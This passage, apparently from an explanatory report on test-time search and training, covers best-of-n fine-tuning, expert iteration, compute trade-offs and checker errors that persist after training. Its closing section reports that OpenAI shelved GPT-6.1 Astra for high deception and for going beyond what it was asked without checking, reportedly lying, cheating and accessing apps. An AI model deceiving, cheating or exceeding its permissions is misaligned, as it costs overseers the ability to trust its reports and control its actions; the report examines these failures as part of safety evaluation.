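score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here r₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the amount of training computation, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If the score starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60% and B = 1, the score is 45% at C_mid and 57% at nine times that amount. Using a larger model raised the ceiling. The scores were averages over 16 samples, which measure reliability, so a run could follow this curve whether coverage at 1,000 samples rose or fell.

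### Moving search results into the weights

Developers can fine-tune a model on its own best-of-n answers, so that a single sample resembles the best of n. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) gives the exact target distribution when a perfect checker marks each answer right or wrong. If F is the chance that one sample is wrong, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each wrong answer by Fⁿ⁻¹ and that of each right answer by (1 − Fⁿ)/(1 − F).

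For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, best-of-16 is right 15% of the time. A model trained to imitate the best-of-16 answers perfectly would reach 15% with one sample. Repeating the process, with 16 samples from the new model, would raise this to 92%, the same as best-of-256 from the original model. Real imitation is imperfect, especially on new prompts, and a problem where every sample fails provides no correct example to imitate.

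Repeating the cycle of search and fine-tuning is called expert iteration. Wang and colleagues used it to build the training data for *AuXSpec*. Other models wrote specifications and programs for coding problems, which software tests and AI judges then checked. On the first attempt, 35% of the LeetCode problems passed every stage, and repeated repairs brought the total to 98%. With problems from Codeforces added, this produced about 19,500 training examples. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on the repairs, so the models learned to fix faulty specifications as well as write new ones.

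Training can also teach a model to do the search itself. Shen and colleagues sampled several continuations of each chess position from a pretrained model, merged them into a tree and wrote the tree out as text. They then trained models to write such a tree before choosing a move. Larger models trained this way had higher coverage at 16 attempts than those trained on the correct moves alone, especially on harder puzzles.

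### Training for the search that will follow

If a system will draw many samples, the best model for it may not be the one that does best with a single sample. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't predict which will work on a given problem. Training for one attempt favours always using the first method, which scores 60% with either one sample or sixteen. A model that picks between the methods at random scores 50% with one sample and almost 100% with sixteen.

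Chow and colleagues' inference-aware fine-tuning rewards the answer that best-of-n would return instead of each sample separately. This shifts training effort towards hard problems, because the slope of the coverage formula, n × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is steepest when p is small. With 16 samples, raising p from 1% to 1.1% adds about 1.4 points of coverage, whereas the same 0.1-point increase from 50% adds almost nothing. In their 2024 experiments with Google's small Gemma 2B model, coverage at 32 samples on MATH rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. When a learned scorer chose among the 32 samples, accuracy rose less, from 26.8% to 30.8%.

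More recent papers make the idea easier to apply. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies how to estimate the training signal when the goal is to maximize the best of K samples. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a small change that adapts any standard method from one attempt to K attempts.

The planned number of samples can affect pretraining too. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) jointly optimise model size, amount of training text and number of samples. Pretraining takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N parameters and D tokens of text, while k samples take about 2 × N × k operations per token of output. Halving the model's size therefore allows twice as much text and twice as many samples with the same compute. They found that the best choice was a much smaller model,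 trained on far more text than the usual guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. All the models they fitted had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying this result to large models requires extrapolating a long way.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose samples cost $0.01 each, and $1,000,000 of training makes one sample as effective as 16. Each query then costs $0.15 less, so the training pays for itself after about 6.7 million queries. That break-even point depends on how many samples the training replaces.

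| Before training | After training | Saving per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 samples | 1 sample | $0.15 | 6.7 million |
| 16 samples, plus $0.002 to score each | 1 unscored sample | $0.182 | 5.5 million |
| 16 samples | 1 sample at twice the price | $0.14 | 7.1 million |
| 16 samples | 4 samples | $0.12 | 8.3 million |
| Resampling until a pass, with 30% of samples good | 1 sample | $0.023 | 43 million |

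The last row assumes a perfect, free checker, so resampling needs only 3.3 draws on average and training would save little. Whether training breaks even also depends on how long the model stays in use. If the developer will replace it after six months, reaching break-even at 6.7 million queries requires about 37,000 queries a day.

Training can improve a model's results without making its answers longer. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) reports that training raised the share of tasks an agent passed in full from 11.0% to 24.5%, while its average output went from 9,803 to 9,733 tokens. The original agent would have needed at least three attempts per task and a perfect checker to match that pass rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise says both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

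These calculations compare only cost. They assume that one sample from the trained model is as good as the sample the search selects, and that training does not make the model worse in other ways. A developer has to test both assumptions before relying on the saving.

### Faults that survive training

When a checker selects the training data, its mistakes end up in the model's weights. The earlier check passes 5% of wrong answers, so if a model is right one time in ten, 31% of the answers that pass are wrong, and the model learns to imitate those as well. A better checker improves a search system's next answer, but a trained model keeps its old errors until someone collects new data and trains it again.

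Careful checking reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. All 3,037 LeetCode problems in Wang and colleagues' dataset had passed tests and AI judges. Each specification has two versions, one that states the requirement and one that a computer can run. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 problems. Manual review and further proofs then found errors in 22 of a sample of 300. In nine of the 300, both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, which no proof of agreement could have caught.

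Narrower coverage is a disadvantage for anyone who plans to keep sampling after training. To limit the loss, Zhou drew eight samples per problem from the original model, applied ordinary RLVR only where at least one was right, and penalised departures from the original model elsewhere. This improved both one-attempt accuracy and coverage with many samples compared with ordinary RLVR. A simpler precaution is to keep the original model, so that a system with a reliable checker could send it the questions the trained model fails. In the ProRL-1.5B-v2 comparison, the trained model solved 2,436 questions and its base model solved 2,563, but together they solved 2,611.

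Training can miss rare faults for the same reason that it can miss rare right answers. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 responses, and training draws eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The fault then has a 45% chance of never appearing, in which case the reward can't discourage it directly. Developers can look for prompts that make the fault more common, but this only helps if they find them.

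### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

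According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra did well at staying within its permissions, so a newer model in the same series doesn't necessarily keep its predecessor's good behaviour. However, the tests may have differed, and Jain's account doesn't identify what in the training caused GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour.

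OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", and the model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. The sequence of releases does not show whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra by retraining it, or which change made the later model acceptable.
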